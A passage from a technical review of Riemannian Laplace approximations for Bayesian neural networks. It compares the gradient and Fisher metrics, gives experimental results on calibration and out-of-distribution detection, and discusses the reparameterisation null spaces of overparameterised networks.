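where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the weight decay. Its Hessian is the same everywhere, so the geodesic equation becomes simpler.

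There is a theoretical reason to doubt this version. $L_{\text{lin}}$ is exactly quadratic, so the Gaussian is already the exact posterior of the linearised model, and bending its samples along geodesics can only make the fit worse. The parabolic valley was an example of this. The argument is weaker for a classification loss, because the Gaussian is then no longer exact. Bergamin and colleagues similarly say that the linearised loss may "over-regularize the geodesics", so that the samples give almost the same predictions as the MAP network.

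The mini-batched version speeds up the solver by computing the loss on a random batch of $B$ of the $N$ training points and multiplying the loss's data term by $N/B$. The covariance $\Sigma$ still comes from the full dataset. Using a different batch for each sample also makes the sampled networks vary more, which the researchers consider useful for estimating uncertainty, especially in the linearised version.

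But the MAP estimate minimises the full loss, and a batch's loss will usually have a non-zero gradient $g$ there. The particle then starts on a slope, and the earlier bound on its endpoint becomes

$$d^2 + r^2 \le \|v\|^2 + (g^{\top}v)^2,$$

where $r$ is now the change in the batch's loss. The bound is looser, and it guarantees nothing about the loss on the rest of the training data. How well a sampled network fits that data depends on how representative the batch was.

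### Regression with a gap, and two-dimensional classification

The first experiment uses a standard one-dimensional regression problem with 150 training points and 50 test points. Bergamin and colleagues trained two tanh networks, one with a single hidden layer of 15 units (46 weights, counting biases) and one with two hidden layers of 10 units each (141 weights). Functions sampled from ordinary Laplace fit the data badly, even after the prior precision is tuned, while functions sampled from RLA follow the data. However, RLA also fails if the Hessian is nearly singular, because the initial velocities become enormous.

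They then removed the training points with inputs between 1.5 and 3 to see whether uncertainty would grow in the gap. They judged RLA's uncertainty there to be reliable for both networks, based on plots. Linearised RLA did about as well as linearised Laplace on the small network. On the larger one, its samples moved to weights that lowered the linearised loss but were very different from the MAP estimate, and its predicted range missed the held-out points. Solving each geodesic on a subset of the data reduced the problem.

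On the banana data, Bergamin and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 16 units and averaged 100 samples for each method. With a tuned prior precision, RLA had an NLL of 0.287, against 0.325 for linearised Laplace and 0.333 for the MAP network. Its ECE was 2.55 percentage points, against 6.59 for linearised Laplace and 5.91 for MAP. Without tuning, RLA hardly changed (NLL 0.285, ECE 2.75), while linearised Laplace got much worse (NLL 0.403, ECE 13.04). These results are the best support for the claim that RLA does not need a carefully tuned prior.

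Linearised RLA did badly on the same data. In the plots it was overconfident outside the data region and near the decision boundary, and its NLL was 0.415 with tuning and 0.884 without. The untuned version classified 85% of the test points correctly, but its NLL was worse than the 0.693 obtained by giving both classes a probability of 0.5 everywhere. With a mini-batched metric, the NLL improved to 0.298 with tuning and 0.352 without.

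The pinwheel data, another toy problem, has five classes arranged like the arms of a spiral. The researchers trained on 350 points and averaged 50 samples. Linearised Laplace was not confident even where there was plenty of data, and RLA gave the most sensible uncertainty estimates. But tuning the prior precision made both RLA and its linearised version somewhat more confident far from the data, probably because it concentrated the Gaussian around the MAP estimate. In a flat direction the geodesic goes about as far as the straight step, so a smaller prior variance there makes the sampled networks vary less.

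### Six tabular datasets

Bergamin and colleagues next used six classification datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small tabular datasets. They used networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units and averaged predictions over 30 samples. The table shows test NLL with a tuned prior precision, averaged over five random seeds.

| Dataset | MAP | Linearised Laplace | RLA | Linearised RLA |
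|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.975 | 0.875 | 0.454 | 0.494 |
| Glass | 2.084 | 1.365 | 1.047 | 1.359 |
| Ionosphere | 1.032 | 0.497 | 0.344 | 0.625 |
| Waveform | 1.076 | 0.640 | 0.459 | 0.575 |
| Australian | 1.306 | 0.570 | 0.541 | 0.833 |
| Breast cancer | 0.225 | 0.327 | 0.176 | 0.202 |

RLA has the lowest value in every row, but its leads over linearised Laplace on the Australian data and over the MAP network on the breast cancer data are within the error bars. It was also the most accurate method on all six datasets. Leaving the prior untuned lowered its NLL on four of them and raised it slightly on the other two.

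However, the baselines were weak. On the two-class datasets Ionosphere and Australian, the MAP network was 86% and 82% accurate, but its negative log-likelihood was worse than the 0.693 obtained by always giving each class a probability of 50%. These networks had trained for 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and were extremely overconfident.

Bergamin and colleagues report that linearised Laplace was less accurate than the MAP network, with 75.0% against 82.3% on the Australian data and 80.4% against 86.0% on ionosphere. With two classes, the difference between the linearised model's two outputs at any input is Gaussian and centred on the MAP network's own difference, so averaging over it exactly would never change the predicted class. Unless something else in the implementation caused them, the losses must come from using only 30 samples. If each sampled model independently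 picks the right class with probability 0.55, a vote of 30 will still be wrong nearly 30% of the time.

This kind of noise also raises the NLL, because underestimating a probability raises it more than overestimating by the same amount lowers it. RLA also used 30 samples, but they probably disagreed less. Linearised Laplace doesn't need to sample weights, because its outputs have a known Gaussian distribution, and drawing thousands of samples from that takes little compute. Some of RLA's lead on these datasets would therefore disappear if the linearised predictions were computed accurately, though the published numbers don't show how much.

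### Small image classifiers

The image experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (photographs of clothing). The convolutional network was tiny, with two layers of four channels followed by three fully connected layers of 16, 10 and 10 units, or something under 2,000 weights on the usual reading of that description. Bergamin and colleagues kept it small because the solver struggles in high dimensions. They trained on 5,000 images, tested on 8,000, averaged 25 samples and repeated everything with three seeds. These are the results with a tuned prior precision, with ECE again in percentage points:

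| Method | MNIST NLL | MNIST ECE | FashionMNIST NLL | FashionMNIST ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.167 | 1.05 | 0.541 | 1.66 |
| Sampled Laplace | 0.871 | 42.11 | 1.026 | 31.63 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.204 | 6.30 | 0.549 | 3.23 |
| RLA | 0.115 | 2.48 | 0.472 | 3.13 |
| RLA, mini-batched | 0.170 | 5.40 | 0.525 | 5.80 |
| Linearised RLA | 0.149 | 0.66 | 0.521 | 1.59 |
| Linearised RLA, mini-batched | 0.167 | 3.23 | 0.529 | 2.10 |

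RLA clearly has the best NLL, but its calibration error (ECE) is more than twice the MAP network's on MNIST and nearly twice on FashionMNIST. Bergamin and colleagues take the better NLL to mean that RLA's predictions are better calibrated, but NLL also rewards accuracy, and RLA was more accurate (96.7% against 95.0% on MNIST, and 83.3% against 79.9% on FashionMNIST). Its advantage in NLL seems to come more from accuracy than from calibration. Linearised RLA, which did so badly on the banana data, has the lowest ECE on both image datasets, though on FashionMNIST its lead over the MAP network is within the error bars.

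The gain in accuracy is a little puzzling, because the method only adds uncertainty around a trained network. Averaging varied networks often improves accuracy, and this may fully explain the gain. Alternatively, training may have stopped short of a minimum. The researchers remark that sampled networks can have a similar or even better loss than the MAP estimate, and a better loss nearby would be impossible if the MAP estimate were a true minimum of that loss. From a point still on a slope, a geodesic can bend toward lower loss and in effect continue the training. If that happened here, longer training would reduce RLA's advantage.

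The image results also weaken the claim that RLA is insensitive to the prior. Without tuning the prior, its NLL on MNIST rose from 0.115 to 0.177, slightly worse than the MAP network's, and its ECE rose from 2.48 to 7.10. On FashionMNIST, NLL rose from 0.472 to 0.528 and ECE from 3.13 to 9.95. Sampled Laplace fell to about 10% accuracy in the same setting, so RLA is far more robust than the method it modifies, but it still benefits from tuning.

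The tuning procedure chooses the prior precision that maximises the evidence computed from the ordinary Gaussian. That value therefore suits the straight-line approximation, but it may not be the best one for velocities passed through the exponential map.

### Ranking unfamiliar images

An appendix to the paper reports how well the same networks separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Besides MNIST and FashionMNIST, the OOD sets include EMNIST, an extension of MNIST with handwritten letters, and KMNIST, cursive Japanese characters. These are the AUROC values Bergamin and colleagues give with and without tuning of the prior precision:

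| Training set → OOD set | MAP | Linearised Laplace, tuned | Linearised Laplace, untuned | RLA, tuned | RLA, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → FashionMNIST | 0.777 | 0.854 | 0.876 | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| MNIST → EMNIST | 0.851 | 0.888 | 0.897 | 0.917 | 0.900 |
| MNIST → KMNIST | 0.877 | 0.921 | 0.930 | 0.953 | 0.949 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.715 | 0.864 | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.895 |
| FashionMNIST → EMNIST | 0.649 | 0.806 | 0.907 | 0.857 | 0.794 |
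| FashionMNIST → KMNIST | 0.718 | 0.846 | 0.924 | 0.910 | 0.886 |

With tuning, RLA beats linearised Laplace on all six pairs, by 0.03 to 0.06. Without tuning, it still leads on the MNIST-trained networks, though by only 0.003 on EMNIST. Bergamin and colleagues acknowledge that linearised Laplace is ahead on all three OOD sets for the FashionMNIST-trained networks, also without tuning.

That exception matters because linearised Laplace ranks images better without tuning in every row of the table, so the tuned comparison shows it in its weaker setting. If each method uses its better setting, RLA has the higher AUROC on the MNIST-trained networks, by 0.02 to 0.04, and linearised Laplace has the higher AUROC on the FashionMNIST-trained ones, by 0.014 to 0.05. However, a user would have no OOD images with which to choose the setting, and leaving out the tuning raised linearised Laplace's ECE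 on ordinary FashionMNIST images from 3.23 to 10.99. Tuned RLA has an ECE of 3.13 and AUROC values not far behind those of untuned linearised Laplace, which is a fair argument in its favour.

With tuning, linearised RLA scored below linearised Laplace on all six pairs, for example 0.809 against 0.854 for MNIST-trained networks on FashionMNIST. This fits the earlier argument that geodesics distort a Gaussian that already suited the linearised model. Solving the geodesics on mini-batches removed most of the gap.

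All the methods score low compared with other work. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, Immer and colleagues' MAP network already scored 0.864, compared with 0.715 here. Bergamin and colleagues do not specify which uncertainty score they used to rank the images. They report only AUROC for OOD data, so their experiments do not show whether RLA gives calibrated probabilities on shifted inputs that still have correct labels, such as rotated digits.

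### What the samples cost

Each sample requires solving a separate differential equation. Every evaluation of the equation takes a pass through the training data, so the computation grows linearly with the size of the dataset. The number of solver steps also tends to grow with the number of weights. Bergamin and colleagues identify this computational burden as the method's main drawback.

The Dormand-Prince method evaluates the equation about six times per step. If a path took 20 steps, a modest number assumed here for illustration, 25 samples would require about 3,000 evaluations. The image networks had trained for only 100 epochs, so sampling would take at least thirty times as many passes through the data as training did. The paths are independent, so running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Mini-batches of 1,000 images cut the work per evaluation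 to a fifth, but they also removed RLA's advantage on MNIST, where its NLL was 0.170, no better than the MAP network's. The researchers did not tune the batch size, and they expect that a solver designed for this equation would help considerably.

### Later use in generative models

A group at the same university has since applied RLA to models that generate images. Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, asked whether sampling new weights around a trained generator would stop it from reproducing its training data. Their models turn random noise into data by moving it along a velocity field that a neural network has learned. They use the training loss in place of a negative log-likelihood, although it isn't one, with a uniform prior. They count an output as memorised if its squared distance to the nearest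 training example is at most a fixed fraction, often a third, of its squared distance to the second nearest.

In a one-dimensional test, they trained a generator on two points, the centres of two Gaussian clusters, and it learned to reproduce those points. They then sampled 1,000 sets of weights with ordinary Laplace and 1,000 with RLA. Ordinary Laplace reduced memorisation more, but its outputs matched the two-cluster distribution less closely than RLA's.

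The larger experiment used a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. For computational reasons, Gegenfurtner and colleagues varied only the first layer's weights. When they moved the weights in the direction of greatest curvature, the straight path produced meaningless images while the geodesic preserved image quality. However, three different noise inputs all produced the same deer. The Laplace Gaussian has its smallest variance in that direction, so this was a stress test and much more extreme than a typical sample.

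With velocities drawn from the whole Gaussian, both methods lowered the share of memorised images from roughly 90%. At larger velocities, RLA lowered it more than straight steps did. This surprised the researchers, who had proved that a geodesic never ends farther from the MAP estimate than the straight step. They suspect the numerical solver caused the result. The reduction seems to come only from noise added to the pixels, and the content of the training images is still recognisable.

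These experiments test whether the weights at the end of a geodesic still give a working model, in a much larger network than any from 2023. They do not test whether the spread of the samples measures uncertainty well, because they include no labelled predictions, ranking of OOD inputs or calibration. It is also hard to attribute the better image quality to the geometry alone. The straight steps and the geodesics started with the same velocities, so the geodesics often ended closer to the original weights, and shorter straight steps might have preserved quality too.

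Only a solver with adaptive step sizes gave usable networks, while simpler ones with fixed steps produced images of "psychedelic noise". Large initial velocities sometimes made even the adaptive solver very slow, and Gegenfurtner and colleagues discarded the samples that took too long. The networks they kept are therefore a biased sample from the approximate posterior, because samples with large velocities were more likely to be discarded.

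## The Fisher-metric correction and the bias it addresses

A geodesic that starts at the MAP estimate keeps a constant speed along the loss surface, which is why it never ends at a very high loss. Yu and colleagues showed that the same property makes samples from the 2023 method too narrow. Under the gradient metric, the quantity

$$\|\dot c\|^2 + (\nabla L^{\top}\dot c)^2$$

stays at its starting value, $\|v\|^2$. The squared gradient term can't be negative, so the ordinary speed $\|\dot c\|$ drops below $\|v\|$ wherever the path climbs or descends. The path lasts one unit of time and therefore ends less than $\|v\|$ from the MAP estimate, whereas the straight step ends exactly $\|v\|$ away.

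A shorter step may well improve the approximation when the posterior is curved or lopsided. But if the posterior is exactly Gaussian, as in the parabolic valley, any shortening is an error. The Gaussian case matters because of the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, which states that, under regularity conditions, the posterior of a model with identifiable parameters (no two settings give the same predictions) approaches a Gaussian as the data accumulate. With enough data, the ordinary Laplace approximation becomes exact for such a model, but RLA with the gradient metric does not.

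### More data make the bias worse

The parabolic valley $L = ax^2/2$ shows the size of the effect. The loss is a sum over training points, so $a$ grows with the size of the dataset. If each point contributes a curvature of 1, then $a$ is simply the number of points. The correct standard deviation is $1/\sqrt a$. Putting a velocity of that length into the arc-length formula for the valley, and writing $u = ax$, gives

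$$u\sqrt{1+u^2} + \sinh^{-1}u = 2\sqrt a.$$

For $a = 100$, the right side is 20. At $u = 4.168$, the left side is 17.865 + 2.135 = 20.000, so the geodesic ends at $x = 0.0417$ instead of the correct 0.1.

| Curvature $a$ | Correct standard deviation | Endpoint of a one-standard-deviation geodesic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.893 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0417 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.00140 | 0.14 |

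When $u$ is large, the left side is roughly $u^2$, so $x \approx \sqrt2\,a^{-3/4}$ and the ratio is about $\sqrt2\,a^{-1/4}$. Sixteen times as much data therefore halves the ratio. As data arrive, the approximation narrows faster than the true posterior does, so it becomes increasingly overconfident.

The approximate posterior also has the wrong shape. The density of endpoints at $x$ is the Gaussian density of the velocity that leads there, multiplied by $\sqrt{1+a^2x^2}$, because the map from velocities to endpoints places endpoints closer together on the slopes. At $a = 100$, the density at $x = 0.0417$ is 2.6 times the density at the MAP estimate. For any $a$ above 1, the approximate posterior has a local minimum at the MAP estimate, where the true posterior is highest.

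Extra dimensions have a similar effect. Yu and colleagues found that the error on round Gaussians grew steadily as the number of dimensions increased from 1 to 10. A Gaussian draw moves in every direction, so in $D$ dimensions with unit variances its typical length is $\sqrt D$. The geodesics on a round bowl run straight out from the centre, so the formula above applies with $D$ in place of $a$. The ratio is about 0.66 for 10 dimensions and 0.14 for 10,000.

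A smaller vertical scale $\alpha$ would reduce the bias. In the valley, the scale replaces $a$ with $\alpha^2 a$ in the ratio, so $\alpha$ has to fall at least as fast as $1/\sqrt a$ to stop the bias from growing. But as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary sampled Laplace, the method it was meant to replace. Yu and colleagues think the missing scale is a likely reason for the gradient metric's poor results, and they leave the choice of scale as an open problem.

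### Undoing the shortening with a logarithmic map

One repair keeps the gradient metric and changes the velocities. The logarithmic map is the inverse of the exponential map: given a destination, it returns the initial velocity that gets there in unit time. Yu and colleagues use it as follows:

1. Draw a point $\bar\theta$ from the ordinary Laplace Gaussian.
2. Build a gradient metric from the Gaussian's own quadratic loss, $Q(\theta) = \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_*)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_*)$, and find the velocity $v$ whose geodesic reaches $\bar\theta$ under that metric.
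3. Apply the exponential map to $v$ under the gradient metric of the real loss $L$.

If $L$ is exactly quadratic, the two metrics coincide and the maps cancel, so the sample is $\bar\theta$ itself. In the valley with $a = 100$, a geodesic must start with velocity 0.517, not 0.1, to end at 0.1, and the logarithmic map supplies this velocity. If $L$ is not quadratic, the maps cancel only partially, and the hope is that what remains is the useful bending.

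Finding the velocity requires solving the geodesic equation with both ends fixed, which is usually harder than following a path from a known start. Yu and colleagues describe this version as somewhat heavy to compute and unstable.

### The Fisher metric

Their preferred repair replaces the metric with

$$G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Y\mid\theta}\left[-\nabla^2\log p(Y\mid\theta)\right] - \nabla^2\log p(\theta).$$

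The expectation runs over labels that the model would itself generate with weights $\theta$, not over the observed labels. This is the matrix that Girolami and Calderhead used for Monte Carlo sampling. For a regression network with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a Gaussian prior of precision $\tau$ it becomes

$$G(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_n J_n^{\top}J_n + \tau I.$$

This matrix is the GGN plus the prior precision. Its inverse at the MAP estimate is the usual Laplace covariance, but a geodesic method requires the matrix at every point along the path.

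Under the Fisher metric, the squared length of a small step $v$ is $\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_n (J_n v)^2 + \tau\|v\|^2$. Since $J_n v$ is the change in the prediction at training input $n$, this length depends mostly on how much the step changes the training predictions, whereas under the gradient metric it depends on how much the step changes the loss.

The geodesic equation for this metric is

$$\ddot c = -\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,G^{-1}\sum_n J_n^{\top}\left(v^{\top}\nabla^2 f(x_n)\,v\right),$$

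where $v$ is the current velocity. Only the second derivatives of the network bend the path. If the model is linear in its weights they vanish, the geodesics are straight, and the method reduces to the ordinary Laplace approximation, which is exact for a linear model with Gaussian noise. In the parabolic valley, a one-standard-deviation draw ends at 0.1 when $a = 100$, as it should.

Constant speed along the path also gives a more useful guarantee than before. It limits the total change in the training predictions between the MAP estimate and the endpoint:

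$$\sum_n \left(\Delta f(x_n)\right)^2 \le \sigma^2\, v^{\top}G(\theta_*)\,v.$$

In the toy network with output $ab$, a velocity of length 10 along the flat direction, with $\tau = 0.01$ and unit noise, makes the right side $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, so the output must end between 0 and 2. The straight step gave −49, and the gradient metric's guarantee still allowed errors of more than four units.

### Why the metric is exact for some curved posteriors

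Rewriting a model in new parameters changes the Fisher information matrix in a way that keeps all lengths the same, so geodesics in one set of parameters correspond to geodesics in the other. The gradient metric lacks this property.

Yu and colleagues demonstrate the consequence on a "squiggle" distribution in the plane. Let $\psi$ be a Gaussian point centred on the origin with variances 5 and 0.05, and bend the plane by setting

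$$\theta = \left(\psi_1,\; \psi_2 - \sin(1.5\,\psi_1)\right).$$

The result is a thin wave. In the $\psi$ coordinates the Fisher metric is constant, so geodesics are straight lines. The geodesic from the origin to $(2, 0)$ in these coordinates follows the crest of the wave in the $\theta$ coordinates and ends at $(2, -0.14)$, although its initial velocity there is $(2, -3)$. A straight step with that velocity ends at $(2, -3)$, almost 13 standard deviations off the wave. Geodesics carry every Gaussian draw to the right place in this way, so the samples follow the squiggle distribution exactly. With the gradient metric, the samples' spread was too narrow everywhere.

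The general theorem covers any posterior that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates turns into a Gaussian. It also requires a prior that transforms correctly under such changes, such as the Jeffreys prior, whose density is the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information. Bayesian neural networks nearly always have a plain Gaussian prior on the weights, which doesn't transform this way. A separate theorem covers the limit of infinite data, where the Fisher version becomes exact for suitable models whose posterior becomes Gaussian. The posteriors of large networks generally don't, because families of different weights give the same predictions. The case for using the Fisher metric with neural networks therefore depends on experiments.

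### A different starting point: the Hausdorff MAP

The exactness theorem has another condition, about where the geodesics start. The ordinary MAP estimate is the peak of a density, meaning probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the choice of parameters. Someone who models a positive quantity $s$ and someone who models $\log s$ can get different peaks from the same prior beliefs and data. The Hausdorff MAP avoids this by measuring volume with the metric. It is the point that maximises

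$$\frac{p(\theta\mid\text{data})}{\sqrt{\det G(\theta)}}.$$

Yu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a banana-shaped posterior (unrelated to the banana classification data). It comes from 100 observations of $\theta_1 + \theta_2^2$ with noise variance 4 and a prior variance of 4 on each parameter. The data determine the sum but not how it is split between the two terms, and the sign of $\theta_2$ makes no difference. The posterior therefore has two equal peaks, near $\theta_2 = \pm0.87$.

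The determinant of the Fisher metric is $6.31 + 25\,\theta_2^2$. At the bend of the banana, where $\theta_2 = 0$, the posterior density is only about 7% lower than at the peaks, but the square root of the determinant is half as large. The Hausdorff MAP is therefore at the bend, in the middle of the distribution.

The researchers scored each method by the Wasserstein distance between its samples and those from NUTS, a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that they treated as the truth. This is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other.

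| Starting point | Ordinary Laplace | RLA, gradient metric | RLA, logarithmic map | RLA, Fisher metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAP | 1.434 | 0.811 | 0.788 | 0.791 |
| Hausdorff MAP | 1.386 | 0.341 | 0.208 | 0.143 |

The three geodesic methods perform almost equally well when they start from the ordinary MAP estimate. In this comparison, the starting point mattered more than the choice of metric. This complicates the neural network case, where Yu and colleagues used the ordinary MAP estimate. Maximising the Hausdorff density directly would involve computing the determinant of a matrix with one row and column per weight throughout training.

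### Logistic regression

Five logistic regression problems, with 3 to 25 parameters, are less contrived. The table shows the Wasserstein distance to the NUTS samples with inputs rescaled to equal variance.

| Dataset | Ordinary Laplace | RLA, gradient metric | RLA, logarithmic map | RLA, Fisher metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripley | 0.106 | 0.236 | 0.160 | 0.064 |
| Pima | 0.149 | 0.274 | 0.210 | 0.147 |
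| Heart | 0.529 | 0.649 | 1.154 | 0.514 |
| Australian | 0.441 | 0.522 | 0.745 | 0.417 |
| German | 0.388 | 0.431 | 0.676 | 0.387 |

The gradient metric does worse than using no geometry on every dataset. The posteriors on these datasets are probably close to Gaussian, the case where the narrowness proof applies most directly. The logarithmic map helps on the two smallest problems and hurts on the other three. The Fisher metric does best on every dataset, though it barely beats ordinary Laplace on Pima and German.

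On the raw inputs, whose scales differ widely, the Fisher metric had a larger advantage (0.112 against 0.210 on Pima, for example). The gradient metric also became very hard to integrate. On the raw Australian data, its solver needed about 18,500 evaluations per sample and 6.2 seconds, while the Fisher metric needed 18 evaluations and 0.008 seconds. Some gradient-metric paths hit the step limit, and the researchers excluded those samples when calculating the distances.

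### A network with 31 weights

The only neural network experiment that measures accuracy uses the one-dimensional regression data from the 2023 paper and a single hidden layer of 10 tanh units, which makes 31 weights. Yu and colleagues kept it that small so that they could run NUTS on the same network. Like Bergamin and colleagues, they also tested the network with a gap in the training inputs. They first used the data as published and later repeated everything with standardised data. These are the NLL values, averaged over five runs with 500 samples each:

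| Method | Complete data | Gap | Complete, standardised | Gap, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Laplace | 3.020 | 3.171 | 2.538 | 2.659 |
| RLA, gradient metric | 0.193 | 1.031 | 0.110 | 0.599 |
| RLA, logarithmic map | 0.201 | 1.122 | 0.121 | 0.706 |
| RLA, Fisher metric | 0.121 | 1.063 | 0.115 | 0.805 |
| NUTS | 0.126 | 0.872 | 0.122 | 0.684 |

On the complete data as published, the Fisher metric clearly beats the gradient metric and roughly matches NUTS. After standardisation, all the geodesic methods do about equally well. The gap is the only part of the experiment that tests inputs away from the training data, and there the Fisher metric has a worse NLL than the gradient metric, slightly on the original data and by a wide margin on the standardised data. Its average prediction in the gap was still more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.564 against 1.646 on the original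 data and 0.122 against 0.149 on the standardised data.

With standardised data, the gradient metric gave narrower predictions than NUTS, as the proof suggests, and scored better in the gap. A posterior that is too narrow can get a better NLL on particular held-out points if the true posterior is wider than those points require. One gap in one small dataset is little evidence of whether excess narrowness more often improves or worsens the NLL.

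On the original data, the gradient metric instead overestimated the predictive variance, and some sampled functions were far off. This doesn't contradict the proof, which compares how far the geodesic and the straight step move in weight space. Straight steps produce wildly varying functions on this problem, and a geodesic can be shorter than the straight step and still leave the region of good solutions. Numerical problems probably contributed. Both gradient-metric versions occasionally produced isolated samples bad enough to shift the mean prediction, while the Fisher version had two minor outliers in one of ten runs.

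The comparison omits linearised Laplace, the baseline that matters most in practice. It also includes no images, no separate set of OOD inputs and no AUROC.

### What the Fisher metric costs

Each evaluation of the Fisher geodesic equation requires solving a linear system with one equation per weight, so the work grows with the cube of the number of weights. The gradient metric avoids this, but the Fisher paths are much smoother. On the complete regression data as published, a sample took 243 evaluations and 0.8 seconds with the Fisher metric, compared with 6,678 evaluations and 34.1 seconds with the gradient metric.

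In a separate timing test with synthetic data, the Fisher version could be faster for networks of up to about a thousand weights. It was slower when there were many data points, because it needs a separate gradient for each one. For large networks, Yu and colleagues suggest approximations such as KFAC but did not try them, and they still recommend the gradient metric despite its bias.

### Some metric fits every posterior

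The narrowness proof does not count against the whole idea of passing a Gaussian through an exponential map. Da Costa, Mucsányi and Hennig (2025), in *Geometric Gaussian Approximations of Probability Distributions*, proved that for any distribution with a smooth density that is never zero, there is a Riemannian metric whose exponential map turns a Gaussian into exactly that distribution. The posterior of a tanh network with a Gaussian prior meets this condition.

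The proof constructs the map one coordinate at a time. In one dimension, the map sends each percentile of the Gaussian to the same percentile of the target. With more weights, it matches percentiles for the first weight, then for the second given the first, and so on. If $\varphi$ is the complete map and $A(\theta)$ is the Jacobian of its inverse, the metric is $A(\theta)^{\top}A(\theta)$. This metric is always flat in the geometric sense, like a bent sheet of paper, so the approximation can be exact without a curved space.

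This recipe cannot be used on a real network, because finding the percentiles of one weight given the previous ones requires integrals over all the remaining weights, and avoiding such integrals is the reason people approximate the posterior in the first place. But the theorem shows that the bias comes from the choice of metric, not from the use of geodesics. For every Gaussian posterior, any constant metric is exact when paired with the matching covariance, while the gradient metric is not exact. Geodesic methods can give very good or very bad approximations of the same posterior, so knowing that a method is geodesic tells us almost nothing about its quality. A practical method needs a metric that is feasible to compute and close to an exact one.

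Da Costa and colleagues also asked whether one fixed map could work for a whole family of posteriors, with only the mean and covariance of the Gaussian changing. In general, it can't do so exactly. The gradient and Fisher metrics avoid this limit because they change with the data, but they aren't guaranteed to change in the right way.

### Narrowness and unfamiliar inputs

Jacobsen and colleagues, whose group includes one of the original method's authors, accept the criticism and write that the Fisher metric "corrected an inherent bias". It is less clear whether this bias harms uncertainty estimates away from the training data, because it is strongest in the directions that the data already constrain.

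Suppose a network has one steep direction with curvature 100 and one flat direction with curvature 0.01, where only the prior acts. The correct standard deviations are 0.1 and 10. With the gradient metric, one-standard-deviation draws taken separately in each direction end at 0.042 and 9.98. If the prediction on a familiar input depends only on the steep direction, its spread falls by more than half. If the prediction on an unfamiliar input depends equally on both directions, its spread falls only from 10.00 to 9.98. This narrowing would make the model overconfident on familiar inputs and leave its OOD uncertainty almost unchanged. It might even raise the AUROC, because the gap between the uncertainties on familiar and unfamiliar inputs widens.

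David (2025), in *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, uses the same distinction between flat and steep directions in a method with a Fisher-type metric. Results from the sampler of Jacobsen and colleagues also provide some indirect evidence. The sampler brings every sample to rest at a minimum of the training loss, so it does not deliberately spread samples in the steep directions. For networks trained on MNIST and tested on EMNIST letters, it had an AUROC of 0.961, against 0.846 for RLA with the gradient metric. However, its dynamics differ from RLA's in several ways, so the spread in steep directions may have little to do with the result.

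This defence of the gradient metric is weaker for large networks. The loss in the metric includes the prior, so even flat directions slope slightly, and these slopes add up because a sample moves along all the flat directions at once. With 10,000 flat directions and a prior precision of 0.01, a typical velocity has length 1,000, but the geodesic ends only 417 from the MAP estimate. The shortening is the same as in the steep valley with $a = 100$, and it affects the variation that should produce uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. The Fisher metric is constant along directions that are truly flat and straight, so it would not shorten movement along them. The two metrics should therefore differ more on OOD inputs as networks grow, but Yu and colleagues compared their accuracy only on the network with 31 weights.

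## Methods that separate the directions that leave training predictions unchanged

An overparameterised network has more weights than the training data can determine, so flat directions make up most of its weight space. Since 2024, several methods have treated these directions separately from those the data constrain. The four methods below try to solve the problem that led others to use geodesics, but none of them solves a geodesic equation.

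Adding an input to the earlier toy model gives a network with two weights and output $f(x) = w_1w_2x$. Its predictions depend only on the product of the weights, so $(1, 1)$, $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.1, 10)$ all define the same function, and a small step from $(1,1)$ along $(1,-1)$ changes no prediction to first order. A direction that leaves every training prediction unchanged to first order is called a reparameterisation direction. In regression, these directions form the null space, or kernel, of the GGN, because the GGN has no curvature along $v$ exactly when $J_nv = 0$ for every training input.

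Each output at each training input can remove at most one dimension from the null space. With $K$ weights, $N$ training inputs and $C$ outputs, the null space has at least $K - NC$ dimensions. For example, a regression network with one input and two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units has 1,153 weights. With 100 training points, its null space has at least 1,053 dimensions.

### Symmetries and directions that only the training data leave flat

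In the two-weight network, every point on the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$ gives the same function, so moving along the curve changes no prediction at any input. This symmetry should add no uncertainty anywhere.

By contrast, in the model $f(x) = a + bx$, trained on a single point at $x = 1$, changing the weights $(a, b)$ by $(t, -t)$ changes the prediction by $t(1-x)$. This change is zero at $x = 1$ but $-2t$ at $x = 3$. With a prior precision of 0.01, this direction contributes a standard deviation of about 14 to the prediction at $x = 3$. This uncertainty is real, because lines that differ only along this direction fit the training point equally well.

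Most reparameterisation directions in a ReLU network seem to be of this kind. Each hidden unit has one continuous symmetry: multiply the weights and bias that feed into it by a positive number, and divide the weights that lead out of it by the same number. The network with 1,153 weights has 64 hidden units, so this accounts for only 64 of its 1,053 or more flat dimensions. Unless the network has other redundancies, such as units that never switch on, the remaining directions change the prediction at some input. (Tanh networks don't have this scaling symmetry at all.)

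Flat directions could therefore add uncertainty away from the training data. But we can't tell from this count how large the effect is, or whether it is larger on unfamiliar inputs than on ordinary test inputs, which were also not in the training set.

### A geometric account of underfitting

In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) used the null space to explain why sampled Laplace fits badly and linearised Laplace does not. They wrote each draw from the Laplace Gaussian as $\theta = \theta_* + v_{\text{ker}} + v_{\text{im}}$, where $v_{\text{ker}}$ lies in the null space and $v_{\text{im}}$ is perpendicular to it. The data do not constrain $v_{\text{ker}}$, so all its variance comes from the prior.

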